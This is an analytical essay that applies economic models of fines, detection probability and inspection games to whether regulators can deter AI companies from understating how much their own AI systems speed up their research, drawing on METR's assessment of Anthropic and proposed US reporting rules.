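# Can Fines Deter AI Developers from Understating Their Internal Research Speedup?

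## What developers would report and why it is hard to check

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind increasingly use their general-purpose AI systems to help develop the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Governments have reason to want to know how much this speeds up research, because a developer working at several times its former pace could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them. Several American groups want developers to report on this speedup to the government or the public. Each developer would be reporting on itself, from records that few outsiders can see, and it might benefit from giving a figure that is too low. An old problem in the economics of law enforcement is whether a penalty for false reports can be large enough, and likely enough, to make honesty the better choice for the developer.

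A developer's AI research speedup is how many times faster its AI research progresses with its AI systems than it would without them. A developer that makes in four months the progress that would have taken a year without AI has a speedup of 3×, and one that gets no help from AI has a speedup of 1×. The figure a developer gives to a government or the public is its reported speedup. A developer understates its speedup when it knowingly reports less than it believes to be true. If it reports a sincere estimate of 1.5× and its speedup later turns out to have been 2×, it has made an error but has not understated its speedup.

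### Numbers that look like a speedup

Developers often quote the share of their code that AI writes. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues noted that several leading developers attribute most of their new code to AI, but found it unclear how much AI accelerates the research (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, RAND Corporation, 2026). AI can write nearly all of a research group's code without speeding up its research much, because the group may still spend most of the month waiting for training runs or arguing about which experiment to try next.

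The speedup on a single task is misleading for the same reason. If coding takes up 40% of a project and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still needs 64% of its old time, so the overall speedup is about 1.6×. A similar gap appeared at Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 measuring how far AI had sped up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR estimated that the company's rate of progress had doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's output is not the company's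 pace. In May, METR (2026) had made similar complaints about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

People also mistake a model's time horizon for a speedup. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a skilled person would need, that the model can complete at a given success rate. It is measured on a set of test tasks, but how much time the model saves in research depends on what else the research requires.

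A measured acceleration in AI progress does not show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have invented those models without AI's help, and the metrics would have shown the same acceleration.

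### Nobody observes the comparison

To know its speedup exactly, a developer would have to live through the same year twice, once with its AI systems and once without. METR used the past as a substitute, comparing Anthropic's recent rate of improvement with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR put the recent rate at about twice the earlier one, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes this result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI).

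That is a wide range for a team with this much access, and past progress is an unreliable substitute. METR's central estimate of the speedup, based on an index of benchmark scores, was 1.9 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae, METR also conceded that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

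Someone then has to decide how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's guess was about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. If that is right, and the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so the speedup is 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7×. But Anthropic's staff already had some AI help in the comparison years, so the speedup relative to no AI at all would be somewhat higher. A company could therefore describe the same month as "about 2×" or "about 1.7×", depending on whether it counts all of the acceleration or only the part it attributes to AI.

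Some sceptics doubt that the acceleration should be attributed to AI at all. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, relays the objection that spending on compute (the processing power used for AI work) has grown even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't settle how to count the compute a developer uses to run AI agents as researchers. One accountant could record it as AI speeding up research, and another as the company buying more research.

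The company also holds the evidence. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures, internal surveys and records of how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, and it interviewed about fifteen staff. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) see much less, because Anthropic had the right to redact and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so an outsider with only the public models would have reached too low an estimate even if nobody had lied.

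A developer could also understate its speedup through its choice of words. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Brinsa is a commentator and his account is second-hand, but if it is correct, the public wording is hard to classify as either accurate or understated. "Less than two" was a defensible summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it was less informative than "roughly two" would have been, as METR apparently pointed out.

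### Who wants developers to report

The most detailed proposal comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law, would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential quarterly reports on the automation of their AI research and development (AI R&D), and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modeled these reports on the quarterly and event-driven filings that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (October 2026) reported on an ARI framework with the same aim, which may be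 this blueprint or another version of it.

ARI would have developers report mainly measures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories, and the share of AI outputs that a human reviews. Figures that developers estimate themselves, such as the human research hours that AI work replaces, would serve only as a supplement, and a speedup would have to go there too. ARI seems to have seen the verification problem and designed around it, but its design puts the most important number in the least reliable part of the form.

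If a filing looks doubtful, the regulator could examine the developer's internal records or send in an accredited private verifier. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the records, though ARI names no amounts. No developer would be penalized for errors it corrects in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would instead base reporting on what a model can do. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that quotes the bill in its report on automated AI research, developers would have to report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. A developer could meet this requirement without estimating its speedup.

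IFP wants much of the same information as ARI, and wants more of it made public. This includes how fast each company's models are improving, what drives the improvement, and how compute is split between AI-designed and human-designed experiments. IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical worries manageable, and points out that OpenAI and Google published detailed technical results as recently as 2020 and 2022. But it recommends against a legal mandate for these metrics, and would reserve mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that specify how models should behave. It gives little direct argument for this distinction, which probably follows from its general tests for new policy. These include whether a policy would have little downside if automated research proves a false alarm, avoid disadvantaging more cautious companies, and avoid creating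 new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse.

ARI argues that reporting should be compulsory because automated research could speed up every other danger, human oversight shrinks as automation grows, and developers have an incentive to keep private the evidence on whether research is accelerating out of control or stalling. The last point seems the strongest against a voluntary scheme, since the developer with the highest speedup has the most to explain and can decline to publish. A voluntary scheme also carries no penalty of its own for a false figure, though general law might supply one. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* mentions the Federal Trade Commission's power over companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems, but applying that power to a false speedup figure would be a stretch.

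No American law in force appears to require developers to report their internal research speedup. IFP found minimal federal or state duties to publicly disclose metrics of this kind, and CNA found no broad duty to disclose even alarming new capabilities. That could change, as President Trump set up a task force on 4 October 2026 with 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, describes incident reporting as a central priority in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of the congressional supermajorities that a mandatory incident reporting bill would need to survive a presidential veto. Both are discussing incidents, though, and a developer can have a very high speedup without having had one.

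### Reasons to go low and reasons to go high

A developer has an obvious reason to report a low speedup and stay below any threshold the government sets, because most of the proposed consequences apply to high figures. Despite ARI's promise of no penalty for truthful disclosure, an honest report of a large jump could activate the safeguards in the developer's own safety framework, bring in examiners and tighten later reporting requirements. In an extreme case, it could help support an emergency order to halt development, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court. IFP raises the possibility of shifting resources away from automated research above a certain speed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators want a power to block models outright.

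Competition gives developers another reason to understate their speedup. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A number alone reveals far less than those details, but competitors can still infer from a high one that the investment is worthwhile. Filing the number confidentially weakens this motive, at least for a developer that trusts the government to keep it secret.

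Developers also have a reason to report a high speedup, which is that it can attract investors and recruits. A company whose AI makes its researchers twice as fast looks about to take the lead, and researchers like to work where the tools are best. When Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it wrote in a filing quoted by Hyperdimensional that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Investors can read that as a warning or as an advertisement. If a developer tells investors one thing and a regulator another, the regulator can look for the discrepancy.

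Because developers have no duty to report the figure, no regulator has had occasion to learn which motive is stronger. A developer inclined to understate will weigh the gain from understating against the sanction. The gain is the money it keeps or the losses it avoids by filing the lower figure, such as months of research lost to a pause. The sanction is the fine or other loss that follows if the government proves the understatement. The developer will discount the sanction by the detection probability, the chance that someone finds the understatement, proves it and imposes the penalty, so even a heavy fine may deter it very little if the fine is almost never imposed.

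Proof may be the hardest of those steps. METR's team spent eleven weeks with the data and still considered any speedup from 1.3× to 3× plausible. If a developer believed its speedup was 2.5× and reported 1.5×, both figures would fall within that range. To prove that the developer knowingly understated its speedup, an examiner would need evidence of what its staff believed when they filed, such as an internal forecast or a witness.

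## The expected-penalty model of a false report

Economists usually treat the decision to break a law as a gamble in which the offender stands to gain but risks punishment. The standard account, Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Becker wanted the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it easily applies to a false report to a regulator.

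### The break-even fine

Suppose a developer can gain G by understating its speedup, is detected with probability p, and pays a fine F if the government proves the understatement. Suppose also that it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, so it regards a 5% chance of losing $40 billion as no better or worse than losing $2 billion for certain. If it keeps the gain even after detection, understating earns it G − pF on average, while reporting honestly earns it nothing. The fine therefore deters understating when pF ≥ G, and the break-even fine is G/p.

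Sometimes detection also takes away the gain, so the developer keeps G only if it escapes detection, which has probability 1 − p. Understating then earns it (1 − p)G − pF on average, and a fine deters it when pF ≥ (1 − p)G. The break-even fine is G/p − G, which is G lower than when the developer keeps the gain even if caught. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, give theft and tax evasion as examples. A thief forfeits the stolen goods and pays a fine, and a tax evader owes the tax as well as the penalty.

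A developer caught hiding its speedup still keeps most of the gain. Suppose it understates the speedup to avoid a six-month pause, and the government finds out a year later. The government can order the pause then, but the developer has already had six months of research that it would otherwise have lost. It has trained models, and its staff have learned how to train better ones. Even an order to delete the models would leave most of that knowledge in place. Detection can still take away future gains, such as further months without a pause. If it takes away a share a of the total gain, the condition becomes pF ≥ (1 − ap)G.

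When detection is rare, the break-even fine depends little on whether a developer keeps its gain after being caught. Suppose a hypothetical developer would gain $2 billion by understating, with a 5% chance of detection. If it keeps the gain when caught, the break-even fine is $2 billion divided by 0.05, or $40 billion. If it loses the whole gain when caught, the fine is $38 billion. The table gives the fines for the same gain at other detection probabilities.

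| Detection probability | Break-even fine if the developer keeps the gain | Break-even fine if detection takes the gain away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 20% | $10 billion | $8 billion |
| 5% | $40 billion | $38 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $198 billion |

A detection probability of 5% can reflect quite different weaknesses. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) multiplies the chance that the authorities notice a violation by the chance that an investigation ends in a fine. A regulator that becomes suspicious of a quarter of all false reports and can prove a fifth of those has a detection probability of 5%, as does one that becomes suspicious of only 5% but proves every case. More examiners would help the second regulator, which rarely notices violations, but might do little for the first, which usually cannot prove what the developer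 believed.

The developer also acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far from the true value because there is no record of past enforcement.

Delay raises the required fine further. Stigler (1974) assumed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a professional criminal compares the present value of the returns with the present value of the costs. A developer that understates its speedup benefits almost at once, while the fine may come only after years of investigation and appeals. If the fine comes five years later and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a $40 billion fine is worth about $25 billion today, and the break-even fine rises to about $64 billion.

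Frequent reporting might strengthen deterrence. A developer that files quarterly, as ARI proposes, and understates its speedup every time for three years makes twelve false reports. Stigler gives the chance of at least one conviction in n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 46% for twelve reports at 5% each. This would help considerably if one detection led the regulator to reopen all the earlier reports. But the formula applies only if each report carries an independent chance of detection, and an examiner who could not distinguish the first false figure from an honest estimate probably cannot distinguish the later ones either.

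### The case for rare, enormous fines

A risk-neutral developer cares only about the expected penalty, pF. The government can produce an expected penalty of $2 billion by catching half of all understatements and fining $4 billion, or by catching one in twenty and fining $40 billion. Catching half takes many more examiners, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. Becker concluded that if offenders were risk-neutral, a government would minimize society's losses by pushing the probability of conviction towards zero and raising the fine to match. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm later summed this up as "hang offenders with probability zero".

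Polinsky and Shavell show that, under these assumptions, a fine smaller than the offender's entire wealth wastes government money. The government could raise the fine and spend less on detection while keeping the expected penalty, pF, the same, and offenders would behave exactly as before.

Polinsky and Shavell count an offender's gain as part of social welfare, so they don't aim to stop every offence. With a fixed detection probability p, their ideal fine is the harm divided by p, and someone who gains more than the harm should commit the offence and pay. Stigler doubted that society puts any positive value on the gains from murder or arson. Complete deterrence seems the better aim for false reports, because the report exists so that the government can judge whether the speed is worth the risk, and a developer that lies makes that judgment in the government's place. The fine needed to deter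 the developer is G/p, which depends on its gain G and not on the harm.

The most serious obstacle is that a company can pay only what it has. Lawyers call a violator judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover what it owes. If a court could collect $15 billion from the hypothetical developer, the largest possible expected penalty at 5% detection is $0.75 billion, well below the $2 billion gain. Setting the statutory fine at $40 billion would not raise that maximum, so the regulator would have to raise the detection probability to just over 13%. Even a wealthy company can be judgment-proof, because at a low enough p the required fine exceeds any company's assets.

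Limited assets are also a reason to penalize the false report itself, without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The government can fine the owner $10 million if the tank ruptures or $1 million for using it at all. Both fines deter equally well, but the owner is more likely to have $1 million. If a law punished understatement only when it contributed to an accident, and the chance of that were also 10%, the invented developer's break-even fine would rise from $40 billion to $400 billion.

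When fines cannot be raised any further, the remaining option is prison. Polinsky and Shavell would use fines to the limit first, because prison costs society more. They add that personal criminal liability can be worthwhile even when the employer could pay, because a firm can threaten its staff only with lower pay or dismissal, which may not be enough to deter them. For speedup reports, this argument favours making a named executive criminally liable for the figure. That would do little about the problem of proof and might make it worse, since courts usually require stronger evidence before they imprison someone.

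Risk aversion lowers the fine a government needs, because a risk-averse developer dislikes a small chance of a very large loss more than a certain loss of the same average size. If the invented developer had $100 billion and valued each doubling of its wealth equally, a fine of about $33 billion would deter it, compared with $40 billion for a risk-neutral one. Polinsky and Shavell nevertheless argue from risk aversion against maximal fines, because bearing the risk of such a fine harms anyone who still breaks the law. The government may do better with a smaller fine and more detection.

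AI developers may not be risk-averse, though. Shareholders who own pieces of many companies can tolerate a gamble by one of them, but an executive with most of his wealth in that company probably can't. A developer that expects to fail unless it keeps up with its competitors may welcome the gamble, because it has little to lose from a fine that bankrupts it.

Enforcement costs are a reason to raise fines, but higher fines can also make enforcement harder. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, show that the fine should include the cost of pursuing the violator. Suppose a polluter causes $10,000 of harm, the regulator catches half of all polluters, and each case costs $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm plus the $3,000. But they also point out that people resist high fines harder, for instance by hiding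 assets, and try harder to avoid detection. If doubling the fine from $40 billion to $80 billion led a developer to keep its forecasts out of writing, and p fell from 5% to 2.5%, the expected penalty would stay at $2 billion. Very severe sanctions may also make juries less willing to convict.

Self-reporting can spare the government some of these costs. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a violator who self-reports pays slightly less than the expected fine. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $100 and a self-reporter pays $99. A developer facing a 5% chance of a $40 billion fine could correct its figure for a little under $2 billion. It might have that much money, but it would pay only if it believed the threat of the $40 billion fine. The discount can't be much larger. If corrections carried no penalty even for deliberate lies, a developer could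 understate its speedup, take the gain and correct the figure once an examination looked likely. ARI's good-faith condition avoids this problem if the regulator can tell good faith from bad.

The break-even fine may also seem unfair. In the example, it is twenty times the gain because nineteen out of twenty liars escape, so the one who is caught has to pay for all twenty. A court may refuse to impose such a fine on a company even if the arithmetic is right, and voters may object as well. In their survey of the problem, Dhami and al-Nowaihi include fairness among the reasons society might reject the punishments that Becker's argument requires.

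### Why such fines are rare

Governments seldom do what Becker's argument recommends. Polinsky and Shavell report that in 1995 the American tax authorities audited only 1.7% of individual returns, yet usually charged a penalty of just 20% of the unpaid tax. By their calculation, a dollar of underpaid tax cost the taxpayer about two cents on average, including repayment of the dollar. They think the government could easily double fines in areas like this and spend less on enforcement.

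Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010), in *The Behavioral Economics of Crime and Punishment*, call the mismatch the Becker paradox and consider none of the proposed explanations satisfactory. In 2011 they found that Becker's result survives in the two main alternative theories, rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, so the paradox doesn't seem to arise just because real people weigh probabilities differently from Becker's offenders. Both theories allow people to give too much weight to very unlikely outcomes, and prospect theory adds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If anything, a rare but very large fine ought to deter such people more.

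Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010), in *Hang 'em with probability zero*, compare the problem with other decisions about unlikely events, such as whether to wear a seat belt or use a phone while driving. Drivers who don't wear a seat belt accept a small chance of death to avoid a trivial inconvenience, and neither bankruptcy nor a court's sense of fairness can explain that choice. They propose combining cumulative prospect theory with the original prospect theory, in which people can disregard a very unlikely outcome. An executive who treats a 1% chance of a $200 billion fine as zero will not be deterred by it.

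Dhami and al-Nowaihi's dismissal of the other explanations seems too strong. The 2011 result requires penalties with no upper limit, and once they cap the penalty, some people offend. Any real developer's assets limit what it can pay. The two say in the same paper that their findings strengthen the case for explanations such as bankruptcy and wrongful conviction, since a faulty theory of choice can no longer be blamed. Either way, a regulator should not rely on a tiny chance of an enormous fine, because the developer may be unable to pay the fine or may ignore so small a risk.

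### How far to understate

So far the model has allowed only a single lie, but in practice the developer can also choose the lie's size, and a larger lie is probably both more profitable and easier to detect. Let d be the size of the understatement, in units of 1× of speedup, so that a developer that believes its speedup is 2.5× and reports 1.5× has d = 1. If g is the gain per unit and k is the detection probability per unit, the developer gains gd from the lie and is detected with probability kd. With g = $2 billion and k = 5%, a lie of d = 1 has the same gain and detection probability as the single lie above.

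With a flat fine F for any proven understatement, the developer expects to earn gd − kdF, or d(g − kF). Whatever the size of the lie, it is profitable only if F is below g/k, here $40 billion. Below that threshold, larger lies earn more, so a flat fine that is even slightly too low makes the largest available lie the most profitable. At $30 billion, for example, reporting 2× earns the developer $0.25 billion on average, reporting 1.5× earns $0.5 billion, and reporting 1×, or no speedup at all, earns $0.75 billion.

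In this example, the chance of detection rises with the size of the lie. If it did not, a flat fine would give a developer that had decided to lie no reason to limit the size of the lie. This problem led Stigler to argue for marginal deterrence, an extra expected penalty for a larger offence. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Stigler therefore wanted both the penalty and the chance of detection to rise with the seriousness of the offence, so that a larger crime never brings a larger net gain.

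Polinsky and Shavell explain that when the top fine is limited, discouraging large lies by reducing the fine for small ones (marginal deterrence) can encourage more small lies. Suppose detection is 5% whatever the size of the lie, and the government can collect at most $50 billion. A developer can gain $1 billion from a small lie or $3 billion from a large one. If the fine is $50 billion for both, the expected penalty is $2.5 billion, so the developer expects to lose money on the small lie and make $0.5 billion on the large one, and it tells the large one. The government could steer it towards the small lie by cutting the fine for small lies below $10 billion. But another developer that could only tell the small lie, and would have been honest at any fine above $20 billion, would then lie too.

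A simple way to make the fine grow with the lie is to charge f for each unit of understatement, so that the fine is fd. The developer then expects to earn gd − kd × fd, or gd − kfd². These expected earnings are highest when a little more understatement no longer adds to them, which happens at g = 2kfd, so the developer's best lie is d = g/(2kf).

The most profitable lie is never zero, however large the fine rate f is. Halving the lie halves the gain, but it also halves both the chance of detection and the fine, so the expected penalty falls to a quarter and a small enough lie is always profitable on average. With a fine of $40 billion per unit, the most profitable lie is 0.5, and the developer reports 2× when it believes 2.5×. It gains $1 billion and faces a 2.5% chance of a $20 billion fine, which leaves an average profit of $0.5 billion. Doubling the rate to $80 billion per unit cuts the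 most profitable lie to 0.25 and the average profit to $0.25 billion, so the government gets a more accurate report that is still dishonest.

The government can close this gap with a minimum fine of g/k, again $40 billion, for any proven understatement, plus the proportional fine. This revives the fairness objection, since a developer that understated its figure by 0.1× would owe at least $40 billion. Alternatively, the government can find a source of detection that works as well for small lies as for large ones, such as an engineer who has seen the developer's private forecast. If the chance of such exposure were 2% for a lie of any size, a proportional fine of $100 billion per unit would make even the smallest lie unprofitable.

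Measurement error creates a harder problem. Suppose an examiner can only compare the reported speedup with an independent estimate, and that estimate is too imprecise to expose an understatement of 0.5× or less. A developer that understates its speedup by 0.5× then has no chance of being caught, so the expected penalty is zero whether the fine is $40 billion or $40 trillion, and the developer gains $1 billion without risk. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's acceleration suggests that the real margin of error could be wider than 0.5×.

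Higher fines can still reduce larger lies towards the margin. Suppose the probability of detection is zero for lies up to 0.5× and then rises by five percentage points for each further unit. With a proportional fine of $40 billion per unit, the developer's most profitable lie is 0.75×. At $80 billion per unit it falls to 0.5×, and raising the fine further has no effect. To reduce the lie below 0.5×, the government needs a better estimate or direct evidence of what the developer believed.

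The harm from the remaining lies depends on how the government uses the reported speedup. If its response grows gradually with that figure, a lie of 0.5× distorts the response only slightly. But if a pause or an inspection begins at a threshold of 2×, a developer with a true speedup of 2.3× can report 1.9× and avoid it entirely. That lie of 0.4× is within the margin of error and earns the developer the full $2 billion.

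### Penalties for honest reporters

Imprecise estimates can also lead a regulator to punish a developer that told the truth. A developer might sincerely report 1.5×, and an examiner might later estimate 2.2× and conclude that the developer lied. Polinsky and Shavell show that such mistakes weaken deterrence, a point they credit to a 1986 paper by the economist Ivan Png. This happens because a fine deters lying only if it makes lying more expensive than honesty, and wrongful fines make honesty more expensive too.

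Let q be the probability that the regulator penalizes an honest developer. Honesty now costs the developer qF on average, while understating earns G − pF. Honesty is at least as good a choice when −qF ≥ G − pF, which rearranges to (p − q)F ≥ G. The break-even fine is G/(p − q), so deterrence depends on how much more likely the regulator is to penalize a developer that understates its speedup than an honest one.

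If the regulator fines 20% of liars (p = 20%) and never fines an honest developer by mistake (q = 0), the break-even fine is five times the gain from lying, or $10 billion for a gain of $2 billion. If q is 15%, lying raises the chance of a fine by only five percentage points, so the break-even fine rises to twenty times the gain, or $40 billion. That is the same fine as in the original example, where the regulator caught 5% of liars and never punished anyone by mistake. If q equals p, no fine deters lying, and if q is higher than p, a larger fine makes lying more attractive.

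An honest developer with a 15% chance of being wrongly fined $40 billion loses $6 billion on average, three times what it could have gained by lying. Polinsky and Shavell note that wrongful penalties discourage people from taking part in an activity at all, and that people who fear a mistaken finding often take excessive precautions. An AI developer might respond by staying just below the size at which reporting becomes compulsory, or by moving its research abroad. It might also overstate its speedup so that no later estimate could make its figure look too low, which would give the government a false figure even though the developer had no wish to deceive it.

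*The Becker Paradox and Type I vs. Type II Errors* uses wrongful conviction to explain why extreme punishments are rare. When its model allows for convicting innocent people and lets voters in effect choose the judicial procedure, it reproduces both the rarity of capital punishment and the variation in standards of proof across societies and periods. This explanation applies better to speedup reports than to many crimes, because mistakes seem much more likely when the evidence is a disputed estimate.

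A stricter standard of proof can reduce the fine needed for deterrence, even though it lets more liars escape. Suppose it cuts p, the chance of fining a liar, from 20% to 12%, and q, the chance of fining an honest developer, from 15% to 2%. The difference between p and q doubles from five to ten percentage points, so the break-even fine falls from $40 billion to $20 billion. The honest developer's expected loss falls from $6 billion to $0.4 billion. ARI's requirement that a statement be knowingly false might have a similar effect, if examiners can find out what the developer knew.

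The regulator might instead protect honest developers by ignoring any discrepancy smaller than 0.5×. That would reduce q without any inquiry into what the developer believed. But a developer that knew about the allowance could subtract just under 0.5× from its true estimate every quarter.

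## Models in which the inspector and the developer both choose

The formula G/p for the break-even fine takes the detection probability p as fixed, but p depends partly on how many reports the regulator chooses to audit. Polinsky and Shavell count the detection probability among the government's main policy choices, because it depends on what the government spends on finding violators and proving their liability. A regulator will probably spend less if it expects little lying, and a developer will probably lie more if it expects few audits.

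Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as part of nature. Unlike the weather, police respond to what people do, so they have less reason to patrol if drivers stop speeding. He argued that the economics of crime had made this mistake since Becker, and that correcting it overturns the usual advice about fines.

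### An inspection game

Suppose that every quarter a developer with a high speedup decides whether to understate it, and a regulator decides whether to audit the report without knowing what the developer did. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Assume for now that an audit always exposes and proves a lie. The developer gains G = $500 million by understating, keeps the gain even if caught, and pays a fine of F = $5 billion if caught. An audit costs the regulator C = $10 million. An unexposed lie does H = $200 million of harm that an audit would have prevented. The regulator does not count the fine as income.

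| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer understates | Developer: G − F = −$4.5 billion; regulator: −C = −$10 million | Developer: G = $500 million; regulator: −H = −$200 million |
| Developer is honest | Developer: $0; regulator: −C = −$10 million | Developer: $0; regulator: $0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the regulator always audits, the developer reports honestly. The audits then waste money, so the regulator stops, the developer starts lying, and the regulator has a reason to audit again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both sides randomize. Let m be the audit rate and v the rate at which the developer understates its speedup.

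Understating earns the developer G − mF on average, and honesty earns it nothing. The developer will mix the two only if they earn the same amount, which requires an audit rate of m = G/F, or 10%. An audit costs the regulator C whatever it finds, while skipping one costs vH on average. These costs are equal when the developer understates at a rate of v = C/H, or 5%. If the developer understated more often than that, the regulator would do best to audit every report, and the developer would then do better to be honest. If it understated less often, the regulator would do best never to audit, which would make understating profitable every time.

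These rates can arise without anyone choosing at random. If one developer in twenty lies and the regulator cannot tell which, the rates are the same as if every developer lied at random with a probability of one in twenty. Tsebelis argues that they also emerge when the players are unsure of each other's payoffs, or when they switch to whichever option has been giving them higher payoffs.

### Higher fines and fewer audits

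If the government doubles the fine to $10 billion, the equilibrium audit rate, G/F, falls from 10% to 5%. The rate of lying, C/H, does not depend on the fine, so it stays at 5%. The higher fine may deter developers at first, but the regulator then finds fewer lies and cuts back its audits until lying is as profitable as before. The expected penalty therefore stays at $500 million, whereas it would have doubled if the probability of detection were fixed.

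The regulator saves $0.5 million per report on audits, but the share of reports that contain an unexposed lie rises from 4.5% to 4.75%. The extra harm is also $0.5 million per report, so the regulator is no better off.

Tsebelis proved these results for speeding drivers and extended them to regulated industries, economic sanctions and the supervision of employees. Rewards for good behaviour work no better than fines. If the government made honest reporting less burdensome, so that understating gained the developer only $250 million, the audit rate would halve and the developer would lie as often as before. To reduce lying, the government has to change the regulator's payoffs. Halving the cost of an audit to $5 million would cut the rate of lying to 2.5%.

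As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin, which found the research on deterrence too weak to support firm conclusions. The review gives his argument little support, because poor data or a small effect of fines would also have produced inconclusive studies.

The result also holds only if the fine already exceeds the gain, G. With a fine of $400 million, the developer would lie every quarter even if it expected an audit every time. Raising that fine to $5 billion would cut lying from 100% to 5%. Once the fine exceeds G, raising it further has no effect. The result also fails if the regulator benefits from large fines, for instance through prestige or a bigger budget. If the regulator valued a $5 billion fine at 1% of the amount, exposing a lie would be worth an extra $50 million to it, and lying would fall to 4%. Doubling the fine would then reduce lying to about 3.3%.

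Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) debated the result a year later in *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*. Bianco thought that the model should have the players meet repeatedly. They also discussed the objections that crime involves more than two players and that Tsebelis had made technical errors. Bianco's objection seems the most relevant to speedup reports, since the same few developers would file with the same regulator every quarter. A regulator that expects to deal with them for years may keep auditing even when it would do better to stop if it considered only that quarter, because developers would notice if it stopped. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studies a patient inspector of this kind, but his inspector faces many short-sighted offenders, whereas AI developers can be as patient as the regulator and can study its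 habits.

### Committing to audits in advance

Becker's followers reached a different conclusion about fines partly because they assumed a different order of moves. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) explains that in models in Becker's tradition, the enforcer commits to a policy first and offenders then respond. In most inspection games, the two sides move at the same time.

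Suppose the regulator can commit to auditing slightly more than 10% of reports. Understating then loses money on average, so the developer always reports honestly. The regulator spends about $1 million per report on audits and suffers no harm from lies. Without that commitment, audits and harm together cost it $10 million per report. Commitment also makes a higher fine useful again. If the fine is $10 billion, the regulator needs to audit only a little more than 5% of reports, which halves its costs while the developer still reports honestly.

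Tsebelis claimed that the order of moves makes no difference. He reasoned that if the police patrol more than the equilibrium rate, the public stops speeding and the police then want to cut back. This holds if the police are free to cut back, as he assumes. But if a law fixes the audit rate, the regulator may want to reduce it and be unable to.

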